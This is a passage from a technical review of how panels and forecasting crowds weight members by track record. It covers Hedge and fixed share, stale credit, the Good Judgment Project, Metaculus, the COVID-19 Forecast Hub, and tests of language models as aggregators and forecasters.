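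Specialists also help explain why fixed share works. Suppose the panel admits a new copy of each judge before every case. Each copy gives the same verdicts as the original, but its record covers only the cases since it joined. When A fails, B's recent copies soon have better records than A's recent copies, and the first 1,000 cases don't count against them. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that adding up the weights of all these copies gives exactly fixed share, with a share that depends on how much weight the new copies get. Starting a new run of Hedge before every case and combining all the runs also gives fixed share.

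### How long a newcomer needs

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, calculate how soon an accurate newcomer overtakes an established member. They model a company, such as a navigation service, that collects judgments from many users, combines them by weight and uses the result to train a language model. After each round, the company learns the right answers and multiplies each user's weight by 1 − a × (average squared error), where a is a step size. This update is nearly the same as Hedge with a learning rate of a.

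If the newcomer's average squared error is lower by at least d in every round, it overtakes the incumbent in expected weight within about

ln(incumbent's weight/newcomer's weight)/(a × d)

rounds. Hao and Duan emphasise that this grows only with the logarithm of the incumbent's lead. A lead of 10,000 to 1 takes just twice as long to overcome as a lead of 100 to 1.

The delay can still be very long. Hao and Duan recommend a step size of 0.031 for three users and 1,000 rounds. If the newcomer starts with a hundredth of the incumbent's weight and its squared error is lower by 0.05, the formula gives a delay of about 2,950 rounds, almost three times the length of the run. Hao and Duan point to experiments in which the most accurate user's share of the weight rises above 90%, but all users in those experiments start with equal weights, so the most accurate user has no lead to overcome.

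They also apply the formula to two established members, one of which becomes better than the other. The logarithm is misleading there because the ratio between the members' weights grows exponentially with the gap in their accuracy. In the three-judge example, A has made 200 fewer errors than B, so the logarithm of the ratio is about 200a. Dividing by 0.15a gives 1,333 cases, the same as under Hedge. A newcomer can therefore catch up quickly only if the panel limits the ratio between weights, as fixed share does, or gives newcomers a reasonable starting weight.

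### Routing among ever better models

Even a good switching rule needs cases to find out which member is now the best. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, study a company that sends each request to one of several language models while developers keep releasing new ones. They prove that for any routing method, some sequence of releases causes a total loss of at least order T^(2/3) over T requests, compared with a router that always knows the best available models.

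The proof divides the requests into about T^(1/3) periods. In each period a different model is slightly better than the rest, and overall quality also rises, so even a mediocre new release can beat the previous period's best model. The gap between the best model and the others is so small that the router can't reliably find the best one before the period ends. What it has learned about which model is best is then out of date, and it has to start again.

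Ignoring constant factors, a million requests would divide into 100 periods of 10,000. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 trials, so with a gap of that size, a router might lose about 100 correct answers per period, or 10,000 in total. If one model stayed best for the whole run, a router could keep the loss to around 1,000.

Limits on how many models the company can run at once, or how often it can change them, make the problem harder, but Li and Li show that the bound holds even without these limits. Even if a panel scores every member on every case, Gokcesu and Kozat's lower bound gives a worst-case loss of order T^(2/3) when the best member changes about T^(1/3) times.

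Not every stream of new models causes this much loss. If a new model is 10 points better than the old ones, a few hundred trials are enough to notice. The bound comes from differences that are just too small to detect in time, and mistakes about such differences do little harm per request. In the example, the router loses about 1% of its answers.

Li and Li also built a router that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. They tested it on 36,497 requests, starting with 5 models and adding another every 5,000 requests until there were 11. It lost much less than a greedy method or a random choice of models. Under their theory, the set of active models should be updated about T^(1/3) times, which here means once every 1,100 requests. Of the intervals they tried, 1,000 requests worked best. Each model's average quality stayed the same throughout the test, so the models' records remained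 accurate, but the ranking went out of date as better models arrived.

### Letting a language model do the weighting

A language model can also act as the aggregator, reading each member's past predictions and deciding whom to believe. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V3, an older model, without letting it reason before answering. In each of 100 rounds, the model received yes-or-no predictions from four simulated experts, made its own prediction and then received the correct answer. In some runs, it could also write itself a short note after each round.

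The researchers used three kinds of expert groups, with 30 sequences of each. In the first, a clear leader was right 90% to 100% of the time. In the second, the best expert was right only 60% to 70% of the time and the rest were close to chance. The third was like the second, except that one expert was almost always wrong.

The table gives the average regret against the best single expert after 100 rounds. The ranges cover two wordings of the task, one about weather forecasts. The majority-vote figures are calculated from the experts' average accuracies, with ties broken at random.

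| Experts | DeepSeek-V3 without notes | DeepSeek-V3 with notes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear leader | 12.7 to 13.9 | 7.6 to 7.7 | about 15 |
| All fairly weak | 8.2 to 8.5 | 6.0 to 8.7 | about 10 |
| One almost always wrong | 17.5 to 21.9 | 5.0 to 12.5 | about 27 |

Without notes, the model was given the whole history but hardly used it. When one expert was clearly ahead, it did about as well as a majority vote or a rule that follows whoever was right in the previous round. With notes, it came close to a rule that always follows the expert with the best record so far. Hedge still did better overall. The model with notes came closest to Hedge when one expert was almost always wrong and the task was worded abstractly.

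In its notes, DeepSeek-V3 often kept a running score for each expert, such as 94 out of 100 for the leader, although nobody had told it to. The smaller Qwen-3-14B wrote down only who had been right in the latest round. With a clear leader and the weather wording, Qwen-3-14B's regret was 32.0 when its notes were its only memory and 13.1 when it had the full history and no notes. DeepSeek-V3's regret was 8.1 with only its notes and 12.7 with the full history.

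These tests can't show how a language model handles stale credit, because the experts' accuracy never changed. But a running score over all rounds is the kind of record that leaves judge A with the most weight after its accuracy drops. A model that keeps such a score would have to detect the recent errors in some other way or restart the count.

Anand and colleagues also trained a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to weight the experts. It had lower regret than Hedge when the best expert changed every 10, 25 or 50 rounds, and when the experts' accuracy drifted. It seems to have made better use of the same error totals that Hedge uses, with weights closer to those of the log-odds rule than to Hedge's. Forgetting probably wasn't the reason, since the researchers found that its memory kept each expert's past errors at full weight. It did worse than Hedge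 when the experts were similar in accuracy or made correlated errors.

The small transformer also shows why a worst-case guarantee matters. On data well suited to Hedge, one trained copy had an extra log loss of 1.51 after 500 rounds, close to Hedge's 1.39. But the transformer's extra loss rose to 47 when an opponent chose each answer after seeing its prediction. Hedge's extra loss can never exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, however the answers are chosen.

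### What the bounds leave out

Most of these guarantees compare the panel with single members, but the reason to have a panel is that it can be more accurate than any one of them. After A's accuracy falls, a majority vote is right 78.75% of the time and the best single judge 75%, or about 213 and 250 errors over 1,000 cases. Hedge's guarantee allows 33 more errors than the best judge, or 283, so a panel can satisfy it and still make about 70 more errors than a majority vote.

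This can easily happen. With a learning rate of 0.5, a judge outvotes the other two as soon as it has made two fewer errors than each of them. Fixed share with s = 0.01 doesn't prevent this, because its weights still depend strongly on the last hundred or so cases. Even if B and C are equally good, one of them will often have made two fewer errors by luck, and the panel then follows that judge alone. The panel no longer gives A stale credit, but it loses most of the benefit of having several judges.

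The bounds also ignore how the members' errors are related. If B and C always make the same mistakes, a majority vote loses its advantage over a single judge, but the guarantee stays the same. Adding four near-copies of B hardly changes the guarantee either, since ln N rises only from 1.10 to 1.95, but B and its copies would then get five sevenths of the starting weight and of the weight that fixed share redistributes. György and colleagues' version of the bound allows unequal starting weights, so whoever runs the panel can divide one judge's weight among known copies. The basic versions also assume that the right answer to each case is available before the next case arrives, which is true of few real panels.

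Treating the majority vote as a fourth member can protect the gain from combining judges. The algorithms only need each member's output and loss, so a member can itself be a panel. Weight would move to A while A clearly leads, then to the majority vote after A's fall. With four members, Hedge's guarantee allows 37 more errors than the best member makes over 1,000 cases, about as many as the majority vote avoids compared with the best single judge. Over 10,000 cases it allows 118 more, while the majority vote avoids 375. A panel may therefore need thousands of labelled cases, with no further change in the judges' accuracy, before the guarantee alone ensures that the panel keeps most of the benefit of equal weights.

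## Forecasting crowds: old forecasts fade, old credit usually does not

Online learning usually treats each case as a single moment in which the members answer, the result comes in, and the panel updates its weights. In a forecasting crowd, a question can stay open for months while people revise their answers. The weights then have to account for both the age of each forecast and the age of the evidence for its author's skill. The best-known forecasting crowds discount old forecasts heavily but don't discount old credit at all.

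### Two clocks

Suppose it is October, and a question asks whether a parliament will pass a budget by December. Ana made her forecast this morning, but her credit is old because her last resolved question dates from three years ago. Ben has fresh credit from 30 other questions that resolved last month, on which he did very well, but he made his forecast in May, so it leaves out five months of news.

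Discounting old forecasts would lower Ben's weight and leave Ana's alone. Discounting old track records would do the opposite. Ben can update his forecast in a minute, but Ana has to wait for questions to resolve before she can renew her credit.

The reason to discount old forecasts is that more relevant information comes in as a question nears its resolution, so later forecasts should be more accurate (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023, *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*). Forecasters' skill doesn't change with how close a question is to resolving.

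### The Good Judgment Project's formula

The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament, handled the two ages separately. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, applied a version of its formula to 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people made on 303 yes-or-no questions over four years. The formula takes a weighted average in which each forecast has the weight

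d × c × f.

- The recency term, d, is 1 for the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and 0 for the rest.
- The accuracy term, c, compares a person's Brier scores with other people's on the same questions and averages the results over all questions resolved so far. Martin rescales it to run from 0.1 for the least accurate person to 1 for the most accurate.
- The updating term, f, counts how many forecasts the person has made on this question, rescaled in the same way. People who update often tend to be more accurate.

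The last step, recalibration, is a form of extremising. It replaces the average p with

p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5),

which multiplies its log-odds by 1.5.

For example, suppose three people's recent forecasts are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The first person has c = 1 and f = 0.5, the second has c = 0.4 and f = 1, and the third has c = 0.1 and f = 1. Multiplying c by f gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.69, and recalibration raises it to 0.77.

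Only d depends on the age of the forecast. The accuracy term counts a question from the first year as much as one from last week, so it can go stale. Suppose someone beats the crowd on 150 questions over two years and then becomes average. Their recorded advantage would fall by half only after another 150 questions, which at about 76 questions a year would take until the end of the tournament.

Stale credit does less harm here than in the three-judge example, where A's stale credit decides every disputed verdict. First, the most accurate person can have at most ten times the accuracy weight of the least accurate, much as fixed share limits the ratio between members' weights. Second, the crowd is large. If 200 people have current forecasts and their average weight is half the maximum, one person with the maximum weight has 1% of the total. If that person's forecast is off by 30 percentage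 points, it moves the average by 0.3 points.

Martin leaves the accuracy term out of the formula for anyone with no resolved questions. Taken literally, this gives a newcomer the same accuracy weight as the best forecaster in the crowd.

### What each part adds

Martin measured how well the formula separates events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The formula scored 0.985, and the best of the machine-learning models he compared it with scored 0.940. But he didn't test the formula without the accuracy term, so the result doesn't show how much that term helped. Recalibration can't have affected the score, because the measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, which recalibration doesn't change.

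In one of the other models, Martin found that a person's accuracy record added no information about the outcome beyond the forecast itself, its distance from the crowd's forecast and the time left. This is limited evidence against using track records, because a good record is a reason to trust a forecast whether it predicts a yes or a no. The crowd's forecast also already included the accuracy weights, and the model sorted the records into only two levels.

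Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, recruited more than 2,000 forecasters and compared three adjustments to a plain average: extra weight for people who did well on tests of intelligence, personality and knowledge, exponential decay of old forecasts, and recalibration. Recalibration helped most, and weighting by test scores helped least. The best time constant for the decay was usually a couple of days; at two days, a forecast loses half its weight in 1.4 days and 97% in a week. They kept older forecasts in the average because some days had too few new ones.

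The weights in that test came from people's characteristics when they joined, not their past accuracy. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) did use past performance. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls, some of which had teams, and followed them over 261 events. The market prices beat a plain average of the polls. Team polls beat the markets once the researchers added decay, accuracy weights and recalibration, with the biggest advantage early in long questions. That result doesn't isolate the effect of any one adjustment.

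Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) added the same adjustments one at a time in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, using newer forecasts from 2,240 people and three statistical models on 375 questions. Their Brier score sums the errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Method | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of old forecasts | 0.321 | 0.249 |
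| Decay and recalibration | 0.319 | 0.212 |
| Decay, recalibration and accuracy weights | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| Neural network | 0.251 | 0.173 |

Here the accuracy weights improved the mean score much more than recalibration did. Recalibration improved the typical forecast but hardly changed the mean score, probably because it made the crowd's confident mistakes score worse. The neural network did best. It learns a profile of each forecaster and lets the weights depend on the question and the time, so someone can have a high weight on elections and a low one on interest rates.

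These scores can't show how credit ages because Huang and colleagues used cross-validation, which scores each fifth of the questions using weights calculated from the other four. A person's weight on an early question could depend on how well they did on later ones.

### A crowd with statistical models in it

The data came from SAGE, a system that combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models. Its main trial ran for eight months in 2019 and covered 398 questions (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023, *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*). SAGE kept only the latest 40% of people's forecasts on a question and applied exponential decay to those. It gave more weight to people who had good track records, updated often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations.

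The best version of SAGE gave a statistical model the weight of eight people of average skill on questions about a data series, such as an exchange rate, and the weight of four on other questions. On a data question, the model has half the total weight if eight average people forecast and a tenth if 72 do. The model's share also grows as people's forecasts get old, because their combined weight shrinks even if no one's credit has changed.

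SAGE treated credit in almost the opposite way. In its best version, people's weights became more unequal as the season went on. Few questions had resolved at the start, so the track records were mostly noise. As more questions resolved, the records grew longer and deserved more trust. A forgetting factor would have limited how much of that evidence accumulated.

The best version scored 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best method in a control group that saw no data charts or model forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that SAGE's way of combining people's forecasts would have closed about 31% of the gap on its own. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own participants brought this to 97%, and including the statistical models' forecasts directly closed the last 3%. Many participants had already seen a model's forecast before giving their own, so the models probably contributed more than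 3%.

### Metaculus dropped its track-record weights

Metaculus' main forecast, the Community Prediction, does not use forecasters' track records. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, it takes each person's latest forecast, ranks them from oldest to newest, and computes a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Because the weight depends on rank rather than age in days, forecasts from March still count as the newest if no one has forecast since.

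A second rule does depend on time. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or confirms it, so a forecast on a question open for 300 days lasts 30 days. Someone who still thinks the probability is 70% can confirm it with a click, which lets Metaculus distinguish an unchanged opinion from a forgotten forecast. Researchers who use old tournament data often can't make this distinction. For example, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, assumes that anyone in the Good Judgment Project who didn't update still held the same view.

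The separate Metaculus Prediction weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. Metaculus stopped supporting it in November 2024, according to the FAQ, which gives no reason.

The gain may have been too small to justify the extra complexity. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction, which is the weighted forecast, had a Brier score of 0.107, and the Community Prediction, a recency-weighted median, had 0.108. Metaculus staff found a larger gap when they analyzed 64 yes-or-no questions related to AI, where the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 and the Community Prediction 0.207. But on 88 AI-related questions about quantities and dates, the Metaculus Prediction was slightly worse, at 0.103 compared with 0.096 on a similar scale.

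Stale credit probably doesn't explain that second result. A staff member commented on the analysis that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst of these questions, and that recalibration made this worse by pushing its forecasts further toward the extremes. Recalibration could therefore have caused the result even if the accuracy weights were helping.

Metaculus does discount the past in one place, its ranking of users by medals. The points for a medal halve every year, so a gold medal that starts at 10 points is worth 1.25 after three years, barely more than a new bronze. These ranks appear on people's profiles and don't affect the Community Prediction.

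### Finding when the news changed

Because news arrives unevenly, a forecast can stay current for months and then become useless in an hour. A fixed rate of decay doesn't account for this, so Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, in *Kairosis*, estimate when the crowd's opinion last changed and give most of the weight to forecasts made since then.

The method starts by assuming a 10% chance that opinion changed between any two consecutive forecasts. For every possible date of the latest change, it sorts the forecasts before and after that date into five equal ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If the two groups differ greatly, and the later forecasts mostly agree with one another, a change on that date becomes more probable. The weight of each forecast is the probability that the latest change came before it. For example, if there is a 75% chance that opinion last changed between March and April, and a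 25% chance that it last changed before March, then March's forecasts get a weight of 0.25 and April's get 1.

Hassoun and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. By October 2017, the method gave weights of 0.8 to 1 to forecasts made since early August and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. The shift in August coincided with news that Trump's campaign had handed over documents to a Senate committee.

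They tested the method on 650 Metaculus questions, scoring each one early, midway and late in its life. The table gives the Brier scores of the medians.

| Which forecasts count | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All, equally | 0.143 |
| Weighted by probable change point | 0.137 |
| Latest 20% only | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 |

Exponential decay did worse than ignoring the age of forecasts. The decay was steep, with an effective sample size of about 19 forecasts on questions that received 893 on average. A slow enough decay would have matched the plain median's score of 0.143, so this is evidence only against fast decay. Ungar and colleagues had found that decay helped, but they measured it in days and applied it to averages. In Hassoun and colleagues' test, decay hurt the mean less than the median. The mean scored 0.149 with decay and 0.147 without, a difference well within the margin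 of error.

The change-point method follows the crowd quickly even when the crowd is overreacting to news that turns out not to matter, and no rule about the age of forecasts can avoid this limit.

In principle, the same calculation could find the date when a member's accuracy changed, but it needs plenty of data from before and after the change. A question with 893 forecasts has enough, but even someone who answered every question in Martin's data would have only about 76 results a year. For human forecasters, the method is therefore much better suited to judging when forecasts are out of date than when credit is.

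### Credit for what a member adds

A forecaster can be accurate and still add nothing to the crowd if everyone else gives the same forecasts. Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, therefore measure each person's contribution. They score the crowd's average forecast on past events with and without that person and take the difference. People with a positive average contribution get weights in proportion to it, and the rest get zero.

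In their example, nine people give an event an average probability of 0.2, a tenth person gives it 0.7, and it happens. The tenth person raises the crowd's average to 0.25 and improves its Brier score from 0.64 to 0.5625, so that person's contribution is 0.0775.

They tested this on 104 current events, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten. After conversion to ordinary Brier scores, where lower is better, the results were 0.117 for contribution weights, 0.163 for equal weights and 0.227 for weights based on each person's own accuracy. Surprisingly, accuracy weights did worse than equal ones. One likely reason is that the volunteers chose their own questions, so people who picked easy ones looked skilled. Contribution instead compares people with others on the same event. About 60% of the advantage of contribution weights over equal weights came from dropping the people who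 made the crowd worse.

That test also used later events to set weights for earlier ones. Budescu and Chen then ran a fairer test on 90 new events, updating the weights each time an event resolved. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of the 90 and improved the average Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121. On the 16 economic events, contribution weights based only on economic events did worse than equal weights. Only about ten people per event had positive contributions in that analysis.

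This kind of credit can go stale even if the member's accuracy never changes. Suppose the tenth person keeps giving 0.7 to events that happen, but the other nine improve and start giving 0.7 too. The tenth person's contribution falls to zero. If the others improve to 0.8, it falls to −0.004. The old contributions remain in the average, so the tenth person still has weight based on comparisons with a less accurate crowd.

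A forecast's contribution also depends on the size of the crowd. In a crowd of 100, the same forecast of 0.7 against an average of 0.2 contributes only 0.008, about a tenth as much as in a crowd of 10. If a crowd grows from 10 people to 100, each old success therefore counts about ten times as much as a new one. In Budescu and Chen's second test, the crowd shrank from an average of 127 people per event to 39, so new results would have counted roughly three times as much as old ones, an effect similar to an unintended forgetting factor.

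They also tested how quickly weighting by contribution identifies good forecasters, by mixing 31 simulated experts with 62 real football fans over a 17-week season. By the third week, the method had identified all the experts and given them 90% of the weight. But the experts stayed good all season. An expert who helped the crowd for ten weeks and then harmed it just as much each week would have kept a positive average for ten more weeks, past the end of the season.

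### Why people's old credit is worth keeping

None of these comparisons tests a discounted track record against a cumulative one, so the case for leaving credit undiscounted is indirect. It rests on people's skill seeming to last, as tournament data from Himmelstein and colleagues suggest, and on results being scarce because questions take so long to resolve.

A rough calculation shows how these combine. Suppose a person answers 25 questions a year, and each score, compared with other people's on the same question, has a standard deviation of 1. If the person's true average gets worse by d per question, the best number of past questions to count, W, is given by

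W³ = 2/d².

This applies the earlier formula for steady drift to a window. If the person loses 0.05 standard deviations a year, d is 0.002 and W is about 79 questions, or just over three years. Discarding old results would make the estimate worse until the record is longer than that, and few tournaments last that long.

The Good Judgment Project did update credit in another way, by reselecting its superforecasters each year. This let it respond to new evidence about who forecast well without shortening the track records used in its formula.

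### AI forecasters reverse the pattern

Neither part of this argument applies well to bots, because a bot can answer hundreds of questions in a season and its standing can fall quickly as developers upgrade its rivals. If a bot answers 900 questions a year and loses half a standard deviation a year relative to the field, the same formula gives a window of about 186 questions, or two and a half months. This calculation assumes a gradual decline. If the developer replaces the underlying model, much of the old record may immediately become irrelevant.

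Large crowds also protect less against stale credit when many members are bots. People rarely all lose their skill on the same day, but 20 bots that run on the same language model can all change when its developer updates it. Their combined weight may be large even if each bot's weight is small.

The age of a forecast is much less of a problem. A developer can rerun a bot every morning to keep its forecast recent, even if the bot earned its credit with a model that no longer exists. A crowd that discounts only old forecasts would then give that bot full weight.

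Bots would also distort the Good Judgment Project's updating term, because frequent updating is a sign of effort in people but takes a bot little effort. Suppose the most active person on a question has made 10 forecasts and has an updating score of 1. If a bot joins and submits 200 forecasts, and the formula rescales the counts in proportion, the bot gets the score of 1 and the person's falls to 0.14. The bot then has seven times the person's weight before any adjustment for accuracy. Metaculus avoids this problem by excluding bots from its Community Prediction by default. A crowd forecast that includes bots would need to cap the updating term or apply it only to people.

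## Whether weights learned from the past beat equal weights

Long track records can be stale, and short ones are noisy. A panel can avoid both problems by giving every member the same weight, but it loses accuracy when some members really are better. In the three-judge example, while judge A is right 95% of the time, a majority vote loses about 31 correct verdicts per 1,000 compared with following A. After A's accuracy falls to 60%, the majority vote loses nothing, while a panel with a forgetting factor of 0.98 loses about 11 per 1,000 because its weights are noisy. On those figures, the panel with the forgetting factor does better than the majority vote only if A is 95% accurate more than roughly a quarter of the time.

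### The puzzle in economic forecasting

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using past errors to set the weights. Some of their methods counted recent errors more than old ones.

In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) found that the most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, responded least to recent performance. They had tried discount factors of 1, 0.95 and 0.9 per quarter. The accuracy of their individual forecasts was unstable over time, which seems like an ideal case for discounting older results. Economists call the success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle.

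*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* tests learned weights on data from a 2020 competition in which teams forecast Walmart's daily sales for 28 days. The researchers learned weights for the top-ranked teams from the first 21 days and tested them on the last seven, for 154 series of sales figures. The table gives the average error relative to a simple forecast that repeats the previous day's sales, so lower is better.

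| Method | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.348 | 0.353 |
| Weights from inverse error variance | 0.347 | 0.352 |
| Mean of the teams that had improved the crowd | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Best single team on recent days | 0.381 | 0.396 |
| Regression | 0.430 | 0.560 |

The inverse-variance weights that go back to Bates and Granger performed almost exactly as well as equal weights. Regression, which can in principle find the best weights, performed by far the worst, and it got worse when it had more teams to weight.

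### Why learned weights lose

When equal weights beat learned weights, the usual explanation is estimation error. Learned weights are right on average if nothing changes, but they vary with chance in the past data, and this variation can do more harm than the small, fixed error of equal weights.

Suppose two members forecast a quantity with uncorrelated errors. The better member's error variance is 1 and the worse one's is v. The best weight for the better member is v/(v + 1). As with the Brier score, the extra loss from any other weight is the squared error in the weight times the average squared difference between the two forecasts, which here is 1 + v. Equal weights therefore lose

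(v − 1)²/(4(v + 1))

per case. Weights from a regression on n past cases lose about v/((v + 1)n). The two losses are equal when

n₀ = 4v/(v − 1)².

For example, if v is 1.5, the best weights are 60% and 40%, which give an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. Weights learned from n cases give about 0.600 + 0.6/n, so they need more than 24 cases to beat equal weights.

| Extra error variance of the worse member | Best weights | Cases needed to beat equal weights | Shortest useful memory length |
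|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% and 48% | 440 | 221 |
| 25% | 56% and 44% | 80 | 41 |
| 50% | 60% and 40% | 24 | 13 |
| 100% | 67% and 33% | 8 | 5 |

The last column applies to a panel with a forgetting factor, because the panel's evidence never exceeds the effective sample size, which is about twice the memory length. With a factor of 0.98, the memory length is 50 and the effective sample size is about 100. Learned weights then beat equal weights on average only if the worse member's error variance is at least 22% higher than the better member's, even if both members have been on the panel for years.

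Each additional member adds a weight to estimate. A regression with ten members has nine free weights, so the loss from estimating them, as a share of the smallest achievable error, is about nine times as large as with two members. Estimating nine weights from the 21 days of data in the Walmart test would add at least 43% to the error variance. The actual increase was larger because this approximation underestimates the loss for such short records.

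Correlated errors strengthen the case for learned weights when members differ in skill. If the two members above have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for the better member rises from 60% to 96%, and learned weights need only about nine cases to beat equal weights. The worse member mostly repeats the better one's mistakes, so averaging the two cancels little error. This matters for AI panels, whose members often make the same mistakes. But only a method that measures the correlation, such as regression, gets this benefit. Inverse-variance weighting ignores the correlation, so its weights would still be 60% and 40%.

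So far, this assumes that nobody's accuracy changes. If it does, learned weights can also be stale.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The most detailed test of learned weights under changing conditions comes from COVID-19 forecasting. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them into one, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. The forecasts covered deaths, and later cases, in each state one to four weeks ahead. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes two years of experiments with the weights.

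Each team submitted a range of possible values with probabilities attached. The Hub scored these with the weighted interval score, which is lower for better forecasts. It then compared each team's score with that of a simple baseline that projected the latest weekly figure forward. A relative score below 1 means that the team beat the baseline. The Hub set

w proportional to exp(−θ × relative score over recent weeks),

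where θ controls how sharply the weights respond to differences in the scores. If θ is 5, a team with a relative score of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a team with 1.0. If θ is 0, all weights are equal. Each week, the Hub chose the θ that would have given the best combined forecasts over the same recent weeks, so the method could choose equal weights whenever they had been working better.

Ray and colleagues tried training windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks and the full history. Windows of 8 to 12 weeks may have been slightly better than the others. They chose the 12-week window and the ten best teams in that period. The main alternative was an unweighted median of all the teams.

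They developed these methods on forecasts up to the end of April 2021. They then fixed the settings and tested the methods on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022, in the United States and 32 European countries.

| Forecasts | Development period, US | Later test, US | Later test, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Learned weights better | Equal weights better | Equal weights better |
| Deaths | Learned weights better | Learned weights better | Equal weights better |

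The later test deserves more trust because the researchers had used the development period to choose among many versions of the method. For US cases, the two versions with learned weights did much worse than the unweighted median, by about 2,000 and 2,400 on a score measured in weekly cases per state.

A few teams forecast deaths consistently well, and their learned weights were higher. The weighted forecast beat the unweighted median nearly every week. Ray and colleagues think this is because deaths follow cases. A good model could use a rise in cases to predict the rise in deaths, so it stayed accurate when the trend changed direction.

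Forecasters of cases had no such early signal. The model with the best record was often just extending the current trend, which works until the trend changes. For several months, the weights worked well because they favoured a model called LNQ-ens1, but it stopped contributing in June 2021, and the weights shifted to another, Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave was ending. The Hub's weight on it rose just as its accuracy fell, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The same thing happened to JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

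A shorter window probably wouldn't have fixed this. When the researchers calculated in hindsight which weights would have been best each week, one week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, for both cases and deaths. When weeks are so weakly related, even the newest evidence is noisy and partly out of date.

Such reversals favour equal weights because the loss depends on the square of the error in the weights. Suppose two members take turns at being the better one, and the better one should get 60% of the weight. Equal weights are always off by 10 percentage points. Learned weights are exact while the same member stays better, but they are off by 20 points when the members swap places, which makes the loss four times as large as with equal weights. Even without any noise, learned weights therefore have to favour the right member more than three quarters of the time to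 beat equal weights.

The European result is weaker evidence about stale credit, because the learned weights may have failed there mostly from having too few forecasts to combine. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models overall left some countries with very few forecasts.

The choice of equal-weight method also mattered. Some teams occasionally submitted absurd forecasts because of software errors or bad data. Such forecasts could ruin an unweighted mean but hardly affected a median. Anyone who finds that learned weights beat an unweighted mean should therefore check whether an unweighted median would have done just as well.

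### Where learned weights win

Equal weights do badly when members differ greatly in skill and the differences last. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* tested ten ways of combining forecasts of hourly road traffic, hourly electricity use and weekly solar power. Seven of the methods used past errors, and the other three were the mean, median and trimmed mean. The weights came from each series' five previous rounds of forecasts, so the records were short but recent. The top five methods on each dataset used past errors.

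The members in those tests were simple formulas, such as repeating the last value or the value from the same hour a week earlier. Repeating the last value for 48 hours is a consistently poor way to forecast traffic, which rises and falls every day, and a few rounds are enough to show this. The best weighted combination of traffic forecasts still had about 5% less squared error than always using the formula with the best recent record.

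The same study used 41 forecasting systems from a large competition, on yearly, quarterly and monthly data. Methods based on past errors came first in eight of nine comparisons, and the median won the other. But seven of the ten methods used past errors, so they would have won about six comparisons even if all ten had been equally good. The "past" cases were other series from the same competition, so the test measures whether a system's skill carries over from one series to another. The systems had no time to change.

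### AI forecasters

Peng and colleagues ran the largest comparison for language models. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events and scores forecasts once the answers are known. They formed 16 overlapping groups from 70 forecasters, each a particular model with a particular prompt. The members of each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, the researchers tested whether any pair of weaker models could match or beat the strongest one.

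With weights learned on half of the questions and tested on the other half, at least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 8 for a plain average. With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% for the plain average. Learned weights gave a better Brier score than the plain average for 949 pairs, or 85%.

This apparent clear win for learned weights doesn't show that past accuracy stays useful, because the random split meant the weights could be learned from questions that came later than the test questions. The main experiment could also put closely related questions on both sides of the split, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first.

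The learned weights don't have to sum to one, so besides favoring some models over others, they can lower every forecast. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.53 and GPT-4o with 0.13. If both models forecast 0.60, the combined forecast is about 0.40. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. Much of the improvement in those groups may come from correcting the models' shared tendency to give probabilities that are too high.

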